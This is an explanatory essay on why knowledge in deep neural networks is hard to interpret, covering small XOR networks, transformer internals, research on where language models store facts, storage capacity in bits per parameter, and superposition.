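# Why the knowledge inside deep neural networks is hard to explain, and what might make it clearer

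## What would it mean to explain a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. A programmer writes the general plan, but the numbers that determine what the program computes come from training, a procedure that adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are close to the right ones. A network is deep when the calculation runs through many successive stages, called layers. Such networks recognise faces, translate, and write prose and software, and everything they have learned is stored in their trained numbers. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 62 million of these numbers, and the largest models have trillions. Anyone with a copy of the network can look at every number, but doing so explains almost nothing about what the network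 has learned.

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) says that more than this is needed by people who run systems where an error can kill people or lose a lot of money, people with a legal or ethical claim to know how a decision about them was made, and scientists who suspect that a network has found a pattern unknown to their field. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The correlation was real, because asthmatic patients got more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away from them.

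### Neurons, parameters and activations

The basic part of a network is the neuron, or hidden unit. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with one further number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function (lecture slides, *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*). A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers could be reduced to a single weighted sum.

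The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and they stay the same while the network is in use. The neurons' outputs are called activations, and they change with the input. A layer is a group of neurons that process the same incoming numbers in parallel, and the hidden layers are the ones between input and output.

### Two networks that compute the same thing

Exclusive-or is the rule "one or the other, and not both". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. No single weighted sum can compute it, but two hidden neurons are enough. Here is one network that does it, network A:

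h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

Cinar and Gaussier (2017), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, take this example from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. Network B has the same shape and different numbers:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

There are only four possible inputs, so it is easy to check them all.

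| x1, x2 | A: h1, h2 | A: y | B: h1, h2 | B: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network A counts the ones in its input. Its first neuron holds the count, its second stays at zero until the count reaches two, and the output is the first neuron minus twice the second, so a count of 2 gives 0. Network B instead compares the two inputs. One neuron responds when the first input is larger, the other responds when the second is larger, and the output is the absolute difference between the inputs.

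With zeros for the missing biases, network A is the list 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0 and network B is the list 1, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Neither list has an entry for exclusive-or. A person finds it by running each network on the four possible inputs and recognising a rule they already knew. This method works for four inputs and a well-known rule, but it is poorly suited to a network that can take any photograph as input.

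The outputs on 0 and 1 also cannot show which of the two procedures is at work, and the difference has consequences. Feed both networks the inputs 0.5 and 0.5: network A gives 1, network B gives 0. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, make the same point about large models. Two of them can behave identically on a test while one relies on robust features of the input and the other on a brittle shortcut, and the test score will not reveal which is which. (The reverse also happens: several different explanations can fit one network.)

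### What a network contains and how it works

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of explanation of a network. An explanation of representation answers the question "What information does the network contain?" The paper compares it to a description of a program's data structures, such as the tables and lists that hold its data. An explanation of processing tells why a particular input leads to a particular output, and the paper compares it to a program's execution trace, the record of which steps ran in which order. For network B and the inputs 1 and 0, the trace is short: 1 − 0 gives 1; 0 − 1 gives −1, which ReLU cuts to 0; and the sum is 1. Saying that the first neuron stands for "first input on, second input off" is an explanation of representation, and someone could have the whole trace without ever thinking of it.

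Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, extends the comparison with software. The parameters are like a compiled program, the form of software that computers run and people can barely read. The activations are like the computer's memory while the program runs, and a neuron, or some combination of neurons, is like a variable whose name is missing. A parameter only describes how earlier activations affect later ones, so its meaning depends on what those activations mean. Olah concludes that finding the variables is arguably the central task.

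A neural network doesn't separate facts from instructions the way an ordinary program can, with facts in a database and instructions in code, so that a programmer can open one without touching the other. The network's parameters both store the facts and determine how they are used. In network A, for example, "exclusive-or" exists only as a way of calculating. To find out what a network knows, we can therefore look at its parameters, where the knowledge persists, and at its activations, where some of that knowledge becomes visible when an input makes the network use it.

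Olah takes some encouragement from the fact that engineers do, with effort, work out large compiled programs. I would be careful with that

 inference, because a compiled program began as source code, in which a person gave the variables names, so there is something to recover. As the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* points out, training goes straight from a goal to parameters, with nothing like source code in between. Whether a network has anything that deserves the name of a variable is a matter for experiment.

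Gilpin and colleagues note that a list of all a network's parameters and operations is a complete explanation, in that it lets anyone anticipate the network's behaviour in every situation. But the list is unreadable. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and carries out about 10 billion operations to classify one picture, so a person following along at one operation per second would need more than 300 years. Any explanation that people can use has to leave most of this out, and the more it leaves out, the less of the network's behaviour people can predict from it. Gilpin and colleagues would judge a method by how it performs along the whole range from simple to complete explanations. They consider it unethical to win people's trust with a simplified account whose limits those people cannot see.

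### Inside a transformer

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. These vectors are the starting values of the residual stream, which holds one vector at each token position. Every layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

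In between lies a stack of blocks, 96 of them in the language model GPT-3. If h is the stream as it enters a block, then the block does this, apart from a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attn(h)
h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is the combined output of several attention heads, which move information between token positions. At every position, a head computes three short vectors called the query, key and value. It compares the current position's query with the key at that position and at each earlier one by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The softmax function converts these totals into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then uses those weights to average the values, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the current position's stream. Separate parameters determine where the head reads from and what it copies.

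The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position by itself, and its build is that of networks A and B on a much larger scale:

MLP(h) = W2·f(W1·h + b1) + b2

W1 and W2 are tables of weights, b1 and b2 are lists of biases, and f acts on each neuron separately. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

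Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the heads and MLP layers contributed. Researchers can examine that sum term by term, which makes transformers easier to study. But there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything, because one could rotate the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. Elhage and colleagues also calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so signals must share dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition.

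### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Researchers in this field define their terms loosely. Lipton complained in 2016 that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as ill-defined and relies on Lipton's distinctions.

Lipton defines transparency as understanding a model's mechanism and distinguishes three forms. A model is simulatable if a person can go through the entire calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has its own intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which is a single weighted sum, one can prove that training arrives at a unique solution. No one can guarantee this for deep networks, and the two perfect solutions to exclusive-or help show why. Even decomposability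 can mislead, because the weight a linear model gives to flu vaccination as a predictor of flu can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also takes account of old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Lipton contrasts all this with post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. For example, a diagnosis might come with similar past cases. People's explanations of their own decisions are also post-hoc.

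Zhang and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms a human understands. Ideally, the explanation is a set of if-then rules, and its terms come from the subject, such as words for language and objects or textures for images. By this definition, the source code of the Linux operating system is interpretable, although no one can keep all of it in mind at once. Lipton would disagree, and argues that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

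Both have a point, because size and vocabulary are separate obstacles to explanation. Linux is enormous but its parts have names, while the parts of the tiny exclusive-or networks have none until somebody supplies them. A large neural network presents both obstacles, and removing one may not help with the other. For example, replacing the parameters with named symbols would help with vocabulary but could still leave a billion symbols to read.

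It seems most useful to treat transparency as a property of a model, and an explanation as a statement, possibly false, about a model. Interpretability is the extent to which people can obtain explanations they understand. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that looks for these explanations in a network's internal computations. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for work that also intervenes on those computations to establish what causes what.

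Zhang and colleagues distinguish passive methods, which explain a finished network without changing it, from active methods, which change the design or training beforehand to make the network easier to understand. A passive method may produce an explanation that does not match what the network does, while an active method may make the network less capable. For example, one active design forces the computation through a list of concepts chosen by people, and its accuracy suffers when the list omits something the task requires.

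### Distributed representation

Researchers knew about the difficulty long before transformers. In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart contrast two ways a network can represent things. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit, so the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. They saw distributed representations as a way to implement symbolic schemes, such as rules and networks of concepts, rather than as a rival to them. But they warned that the symbolic description might capture only the coarse features of what the units do, in which case translating a network into symbols would lose the finer detail.

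Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, showed that a network could learn such patterns by itself. He trained it on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and 24 people in all. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to name the right relatives. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about which people were alike. The information about the person then had to pass through only six hidden units. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in another.

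When Hinton examined the six units, he found that one distinguished English from Italian people, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had given the network these categories. In an early attempt to make a network easier to interpret, Hinton had also shrunk every weight by 0.2% after each training step, so that only the useful ones stayed large. But his interpretation depended on already knowing the family trees. The same six columns of weights would have been much harder to interpret if the subject had been unfamiliar.

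A great advantage of distributed representation is that it generalises. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training stores this fact by changing a very large number of weights very slightly. These changes add up for the pattern of activity that represents chimpanzees and mostly cancel out for unrelated patterns. The pattern for gorillas resembles the one for chimpanzees, so the same changes also make the network more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. However, every weight helps to store many facts at once, and Hinton and colleagues concluded that no single fact is stored in a particular place in the network.

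## Where in a network is a fact stored?

A language model that reads "The capital of France is" continues with "Paris". The answer isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from the parameters. Researchers have tested whether Hinton and colleagues' conclusion about where facts are stored also holds for transformers, mostly by interfering with one part of a model and checking which facts it can still produce.

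### From the prompt to the answer

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the usual account of what happens in between. Early attention heads gather the tokens of a name at the position of its last token, which matters more for "Angela Merkel" than for "France". In a step called enrichment, early MLP layers then add attributes of the entity to the residual stream at that position, so the vector for France comes to carry information about its capital, language and so on. Information about the relation, "capital of", moves forward to the last token of the prompt, "is". There, attention heads use it to pick out the matching attribute from the position of "France", and "Paris" gets the highest score.

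Word order can change this. In "France's capital is", the relation comes after the entity, so some of the lookup can happen at the later positions.

### An MLP layer as a memory

Enrichment needs a store to draw on. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the MLP layers are that store. Their reading starts from the formula for an MLP layer, W2·f(W1·h + b1) + b2. Leave out the biases, write x for the incoming vector, k_i for row i of W1 and v_i for column i of W2, and the same calculation becomes a sum with one term per neuron:

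MLP(x) = Σ f(k_i · x) · v_i

The vector k_i is the neuron's key. The product k_i · x is large when x points in a similar direction, so the key detects a context. The vector v_i is the neuron's value. The neuron adds v_i to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, which can raise the final score of particular words.

So far this is only algebra, and it applies equally to the exclusive-or networks, which store no facts about the world. But a memory of this form can work. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) constructs one by hand. Each item is represented by a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, so multiplying an item's vector by itself gives 1 and multiplying it by any other gives 0. The function f is squaring. For a world with two countries, two capitals and one relation, the construction has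 one neuron for each pair of a country and a possible answer. The input for our question is the sum of the vectors for "France" and "capital".

| Pair | Key | k · x | Squared | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | France + capital | 2 | 4 | Paris |
| France, Rome | France | 1 | 1 | Rome |
| Italy, Paris | Italy | 0 | 0 | Paris |
| Italy, Rome | Italy + capital | 1 | 1 | Rome |

Paris scores 4 and Rome scores 1 + 1 = 2. Without the squaring they would tie at 2, so the memory depends on the nonlinear function.

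In this memory, anyone can point to the neuron that holds "Paris is the capital of France", but the memory has to be large. Huang and colleagues use three neurons per pair so that they can also look up the country from the capital and the relation from both. With 200 countries and 200 capitals, there are 40,000 possible pairs, which would take 120,000 neurons. If the vectors may overlap slightly, the number of parameters needed grows nearly linearly with the number of facts, but then there is no reason to expect particular neurons to correspond neatly to particular facts.

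### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing to look for where a model stores a fact. They ran the model on a prompt and saved its activations. Then they ran it again with noise added to the subject's tokens, which spoiled the answer, and restored the saved activations one point at a time. If restoring a single point brought the answer back, that point mattered for the fact. Restoring MLP activations had the strongest effect around the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject.

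They then edited facts there by treating the second weight matrix of one MLP layer as a memory and changing it so that the key for a subject led to a new value. After one such edit, a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Tracing and editing seemed to support each other, since researchers could find a layer, change it and see the fact change.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layers where edits worked best were often different from the ones that tracing had picked out, so tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. A successful edit shows that a layer influences the answer, but not that the fact was stored there before the edit.

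### Entity cells

The best case for a precise location comes from work on neurons that respond to one entity whatever the prompt asks about it. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, call them entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to a single person. For each of 200 well-known entities they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They rescaled each activation by its mean and spread over 399 general prompts. If z is the rescaled activation, a neuron's score is

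S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron gets a high score if it is far from its usual level, by about the same amount, in all the prompts about that entity. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate.

In Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 28 layers, 99% of the candidate neurons were in layers 0 to 5. The candidate for Barack Obama is neuron 10,941 of layer 2. When Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by −3, a score for the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump fell only to 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed this kind of test.

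They also tested whether activating an entity's neuron could make the model recall facts about that entity. In a question such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they gave X the average vector of all the entities and then activated the Obama neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name present. The model's five most likely first tokens included a correct one in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the Obama neuron, and versions of "Paris" in several scripts also shared one neuron.

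Some of this strength may come from the method. Multiplying by −3 removes a neuron's contribution and also adds three times its opposite. That might push the residual stream away from Obama even if other neurons carry the same information. Yona and colleagues also chose the best of nine injection strengths for each entity, which they acknowledge is optimistic. A few of the neurons look more like detectors of a word than of an entity. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy.

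The larger problem is that the result is much weaker in other model families. The injections in this comparison used up to five neurons per entity, though in Qwen2.5-7B a single neuron was enough for all but one of the successes.

| Model | Candidates that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of these, entities recovered by injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
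| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Even in Qwen2.5-7B, Obama's entity cell is active whether the question is about his wife or his birthplace, so the cell isn't itself a stored fact and can't determine the answer alone. Yona and colleagues think of an entity cell as an access point to facts that the network holds in a distributed form.

### Several paths to the same fact

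Hochman and colleagues studied how the fact gets into the entity's vector, using 2,000 prompts on each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first froze the vector at Merkel's position after a certain layer, so that every later layer received the same vector there, and looked for the earliest layer after which they could freeze it and still get the answer "German". On average this was layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen3.

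Next they looked for layers the process didn't need. To bypass a layer, they carried Merkel's vector past it and ran the layer on activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still answered "German", that layer wasn't necessary for Merkel. The search skips as many layers as possible at each step and ends with a path, a set of layers that together are enough to produce the answer.

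The paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen3, counting the initial token vector as a step, so a typical fact is supplied by several layers. About 79% of the paths in Qwen3 skipped at least one layer, compared with only 33% in Llama. The word "non-contiguous" in the paper's title therefore describes Qwen3 much better than Llama.

When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into deeper layers, they found a second working path for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen3. These paths were longer and ended on average around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen3. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

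This is weaker than finding several copies of a fact. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether a model uses the deeper paths when nobody interferes with it, and they say these paths could be remnants of training. The depth also depends on the method. When they bypassed layers without feeding in the activations about Bill Gates, the alternative paths ended three or four layers later. But their search tries only some of the possible combinations, so there may be many more paths than they found.

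They suggest that this explains the mismatch between tracing and editing. If the entity's vector has to go through several transformations, editing any one of them can work, wherever the knowledge is stored. That seems plausible to me, but they didn't test it by editing facts.

### Different parameters for different questions

A database would use the same entry to answer "What is the capital of France?" and to complete "The capital of France is ___". In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether language models do too. They tracked 230 facts across published versions of OLMo-3-7B from different points in its training, testing each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the model relies on a single shared entry, then once it can name Paris in one format and is generally competent in another,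 it should be able to use the fact in the second format too. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, it couldn't do so by the expected point in training. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3%.

They then looked for the parameters involved, in four other models. For each combination of a fact and a format, they trained a mask, which is a selection of attention heads and MLP neurons. The training favours a small selection that meets three conditions:

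- Setting the selected parts to zero spoils the answer.
- When a placeholder replaces "France" in the prompt, restoring the activations of the selected parts brings the answer back.
- Neither operation affects other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.

They found such selections in every model. For facts about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a selection reduced accuracy on its own combination by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, and by at most 8% on the others. They measured this on phrasings they had not used to train the masks.

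The third condition excludes any part that several formats share, so the method couldn't have found a common store of facts even if there was one. The selected parts might also just connect a fact to a format, with the fact itself stored elsewhere. I think the training result is better evidence against a single entry per fact, because it doesn't depend on what the masks were trained to find, though a shared store with separate routes for reading it could produce some of the same failures.

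### Distributed but readable

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, which fits their wider finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once.

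One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. A person can understand this contribution, although the neuron holds neither fact by itself. To tell which John is meant and why, they would also need to examine the other neurons involved. So a fact without its own location can still be explained if someone can work out how the understandable contributions combine.

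### Where these findings conflict

Yona and colleagues suppress recall with one neuron, while Shone and Dunlap usually need many. These results may be compatible, because the single-neuron effect is strong in Qwen2.5-7B but weak in Llama, the model family that contains the "John" neuron. Multiplying a neuron by −3 is also a much harsher intervention than switching it off. If other neurons compensate for an entity cell that is only switched off, that would explain most of the disagreement.

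Entity cells and redundant paths may conflict. If the model needs the Obama neuron in layer 2 to recall facts about him, no path that bypasses layer 2 should lead to those facts. Hochman and colleagues found alternative paths that rely on a deeper set of layers, but in Llama and Qwen3, where the evidence for entity cells is weaker. Searching for such paths in Qwen2.5-7B would help settle whether the conflict is real.

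Entity cells and task-specific parameters are easier to reconcile, because an entity cell helps the model identify whom or what a question is about, while the masks pick out parameters specific to one fact in one format. A neuron used for all questions about France would fail the masks' third condition, so Elhelo and colleagues would have missed it even if it were essential.

None of this supports the idea that "Paris is the capital of France" is stored in one slot of one MLP layer, which Hochman and colleagues call "simplistic and misleading". The formula for an MLP layer as a memory is still correct, because it only describes what the layer computes, but a single term of the sum need not correspond to a fact.

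### How many facts fit

It is possible to measure how much a network has stored without knowing where. The unit is the bit, the information in one answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and a choice among M equally likely options takes log2(M) bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each of them random attributes:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
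|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| City of work | fixed by the employer | 0 |

That makes about 47 bits per person, apart from the name and pronoun. The city of work adds nothing because the employer determines it. Allen-Zhu and Li turned the attributes into short biographies, trained models of many sizes on them from scratch, and used each model's performance to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times.

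For a model with 7 billion parameters, the sum is

7,000,000,000 × 2 bits = 14,000,000,000 bits = 1.75 gigabytes

A model with 7 billion parameters would store 14 billion bits of knowledge at 2 bits per parameter, and half that at 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li believe 14 billion bits is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They estimate that these sources contain about 20.5 billion words, so their comparison assumes less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. The comparison is much less certain than their measurement of bits per parameter, which used facts about invented people.

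Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models with no MLP layers came close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 presentations, so a transformer doesn't need MLP layers to store facts. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits each didn't reduce capacity, which means that the facts took up a quarter of the available space. With 4 bits per parameter, capacity fell to 0.7 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the network must store its knowledge very compactly across all its layers.

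Morris and colleagues found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, for models trained on random sequences. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters would hold 25.2 billion bits, or 3.15 gigabytes. A model trained on random sequences only has to memorise them, whereas one trained on biographies also has to learn how English sentences express the facts and associate each attribute with a name of several tokens. The amount of training matters too, as the drop from 2 bits to 1 shows. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time to measure how much each contributes to the difference, so I would treat both figures as specific to their data and training, rather than as a constant of transformers.

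Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, published in October, tried to remove some of these complications. Their facts are random triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), with one token for each entity and each relation. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise all N facts, tuned the training settings at length, and allowed up to 40,000 presentations of each fact. The width d that they needed fits

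d = 2.756 · ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

for N between 45 and 49,920. With larger N, doubling the number of facts adds only about two dimensions. Basareh and colleagues describe this as capacity that grows exponentially with width, and they suggest that language models may be able to hold substantially more than earlier estimates indicated.

But the formula leaves out the table that holds a vector for every token. At N = 49,920 there are 16,640 entities and 3 relations, and the width is 19:

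token table: 16,643 × 19 = 316,217 parameters
everything else: 4,617 parameters
information: 49,920 × log2(16,640) ≈ 700,000 bits

This comes to about 2.2 bits per parameter. Across their six largest datasets, Basareh and colleagues get between 2.04 and 2.19 bits when they count every parameter, close to the result of Allen-Zhu and Li. The 4,617 parameters outside the token vectors couldn't hold 700,000 bits even at 32 bits each, so most of the information must be in the token vectors. A large language model has a fixed vocabulary, so it can't add a new vector for every entity. Basareh and colleagues didn't test whether their formula holds under that restriction.

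### Absent, or stored and not recalled

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to produce it from that question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these cases for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They count a fact as encoded if the model, given the original passage up to the missing part, can supply that part either by continuing the text or by answering a question about it. They count a fact as known if the model can answer four ordinary questions about it. In the Oasis example, the answer is the club for two questions and the band for the other two. In each case, more than half of the gradable answers must be correct.

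In one study, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without thinking (writing out intermediate steps before the answer). Across all the models studied, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Models encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. When questions reversed the direction of a fact, models often failed to produce an answer that they could select from a multiple-choice list.

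The definitions account for part of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds once in a helpful context, but it counts as known only if the model succeeds on all four questions. Developers are also especially likely to train on Wikipedia, so models may encode a smaller share of the facts about other subjects. Calderon and colleagues looked only at answers, so "encoded" here means that a particular kind of prompt can bring the fact out, and implies nothing about which parameters hold it.

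Elhelo and colleagues suggest that thinking may help because writing out intermediate steps lets a model reach a fact through parameters it would otherwise use for a different kind of question. When they switched off the parameters specific to one format, thinking recovered much of the lost performance. When they switched off those for other formats, performance fell more with thinking than with direct answering.

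The distinction matters most when developers want to remove a fact from a model. They sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous material, then check that it no longer answers questions about it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models trained to unlearn cybersecurity material. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge but leave it in the parameters, where another prompt or further training might bring it out again.

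## Does each neuron have a meaning of its own?

The view that most neurons have a meaning a person could put into words is recent. For most of the past decade, researchers thought that few did. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In the best-known case, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

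Such a neuron is a poor unit for an explanation. Its activation alone doesn't show whether the picture contains a cat or a car, and its weights to later neurons are just as ambiguous, because each weight passes on the neuron's response to both.

### Why researchers stopped reading neurons one by one

DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from trained networks, measured how much performance fell, and found that the easily interpreted neurons were no more important than the confusing ones. An explanation that covered only the clear neurons would therefore have left out much of what the networks relied on.

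Clear neurons also seemed to be rare in language models. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL and wrote a description of the neuron. It then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real values. Nick Cammarata, who founded the project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

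*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Anthropic decided that neurons were the wrong unit to study, and much of the field moved on to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations using a larger set of more readable features.

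### A toy model of superposition

The leading explanation for all this was superposition. On this view, a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it lets features share them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to analyse completely. The network takes in n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature, squeezes them into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to reconstruct the originals:

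h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per feature, and that column is the feature's direction in the hidden space. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the direction in which it wrote it. Training tries to make this loss small:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The sums run over all inputs x and all features i, and I_i is the importance of feature i. Each feature is independently zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Most real features are very sparse. For example, few sentences are about the Eiffel Tower, and few photographs contain a zebra.

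Take three features and two hidden numbers. Two directions can be at right angles, but there is no room for a third, so spread all three evenly, at 120° to each other:

w1 = (1, 0)
w2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
w3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The product of any direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. Leave the biases at zero.

| Features present | WᵀWx | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
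| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one of the three features is active, the network recovers it exactly, because ReLU removes the negative interference with the other two. When two are active, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and the network recovers none of them.

Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often features occur together. Suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1, is 1 with probability p, and has an importance of 1. The network could give two features a dimension each and ignore the third. The best it can then do for the third is always to guess its average, p, for an expected loss of p(1 − p). The overlapping arrangement loses 0.5 when exactly two features are active and 3 when all three are:

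0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3 × p³ = 1.5p²(1 + p)

| Chance that a feature is active | Loss, third feature ignored | Loss, all three overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0165 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

The two arrangements do equally well at p = 1/3. Below that, overlap does better, and its advantage grows quickly as the features become rarer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues saw the same shift in networks they trained. A network represented only the most important features when features were common, but it represented more features than it had dimensions when they were rare, often in regular figures such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. One version, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes for a general audience, had 400 features and only 30 neurons.

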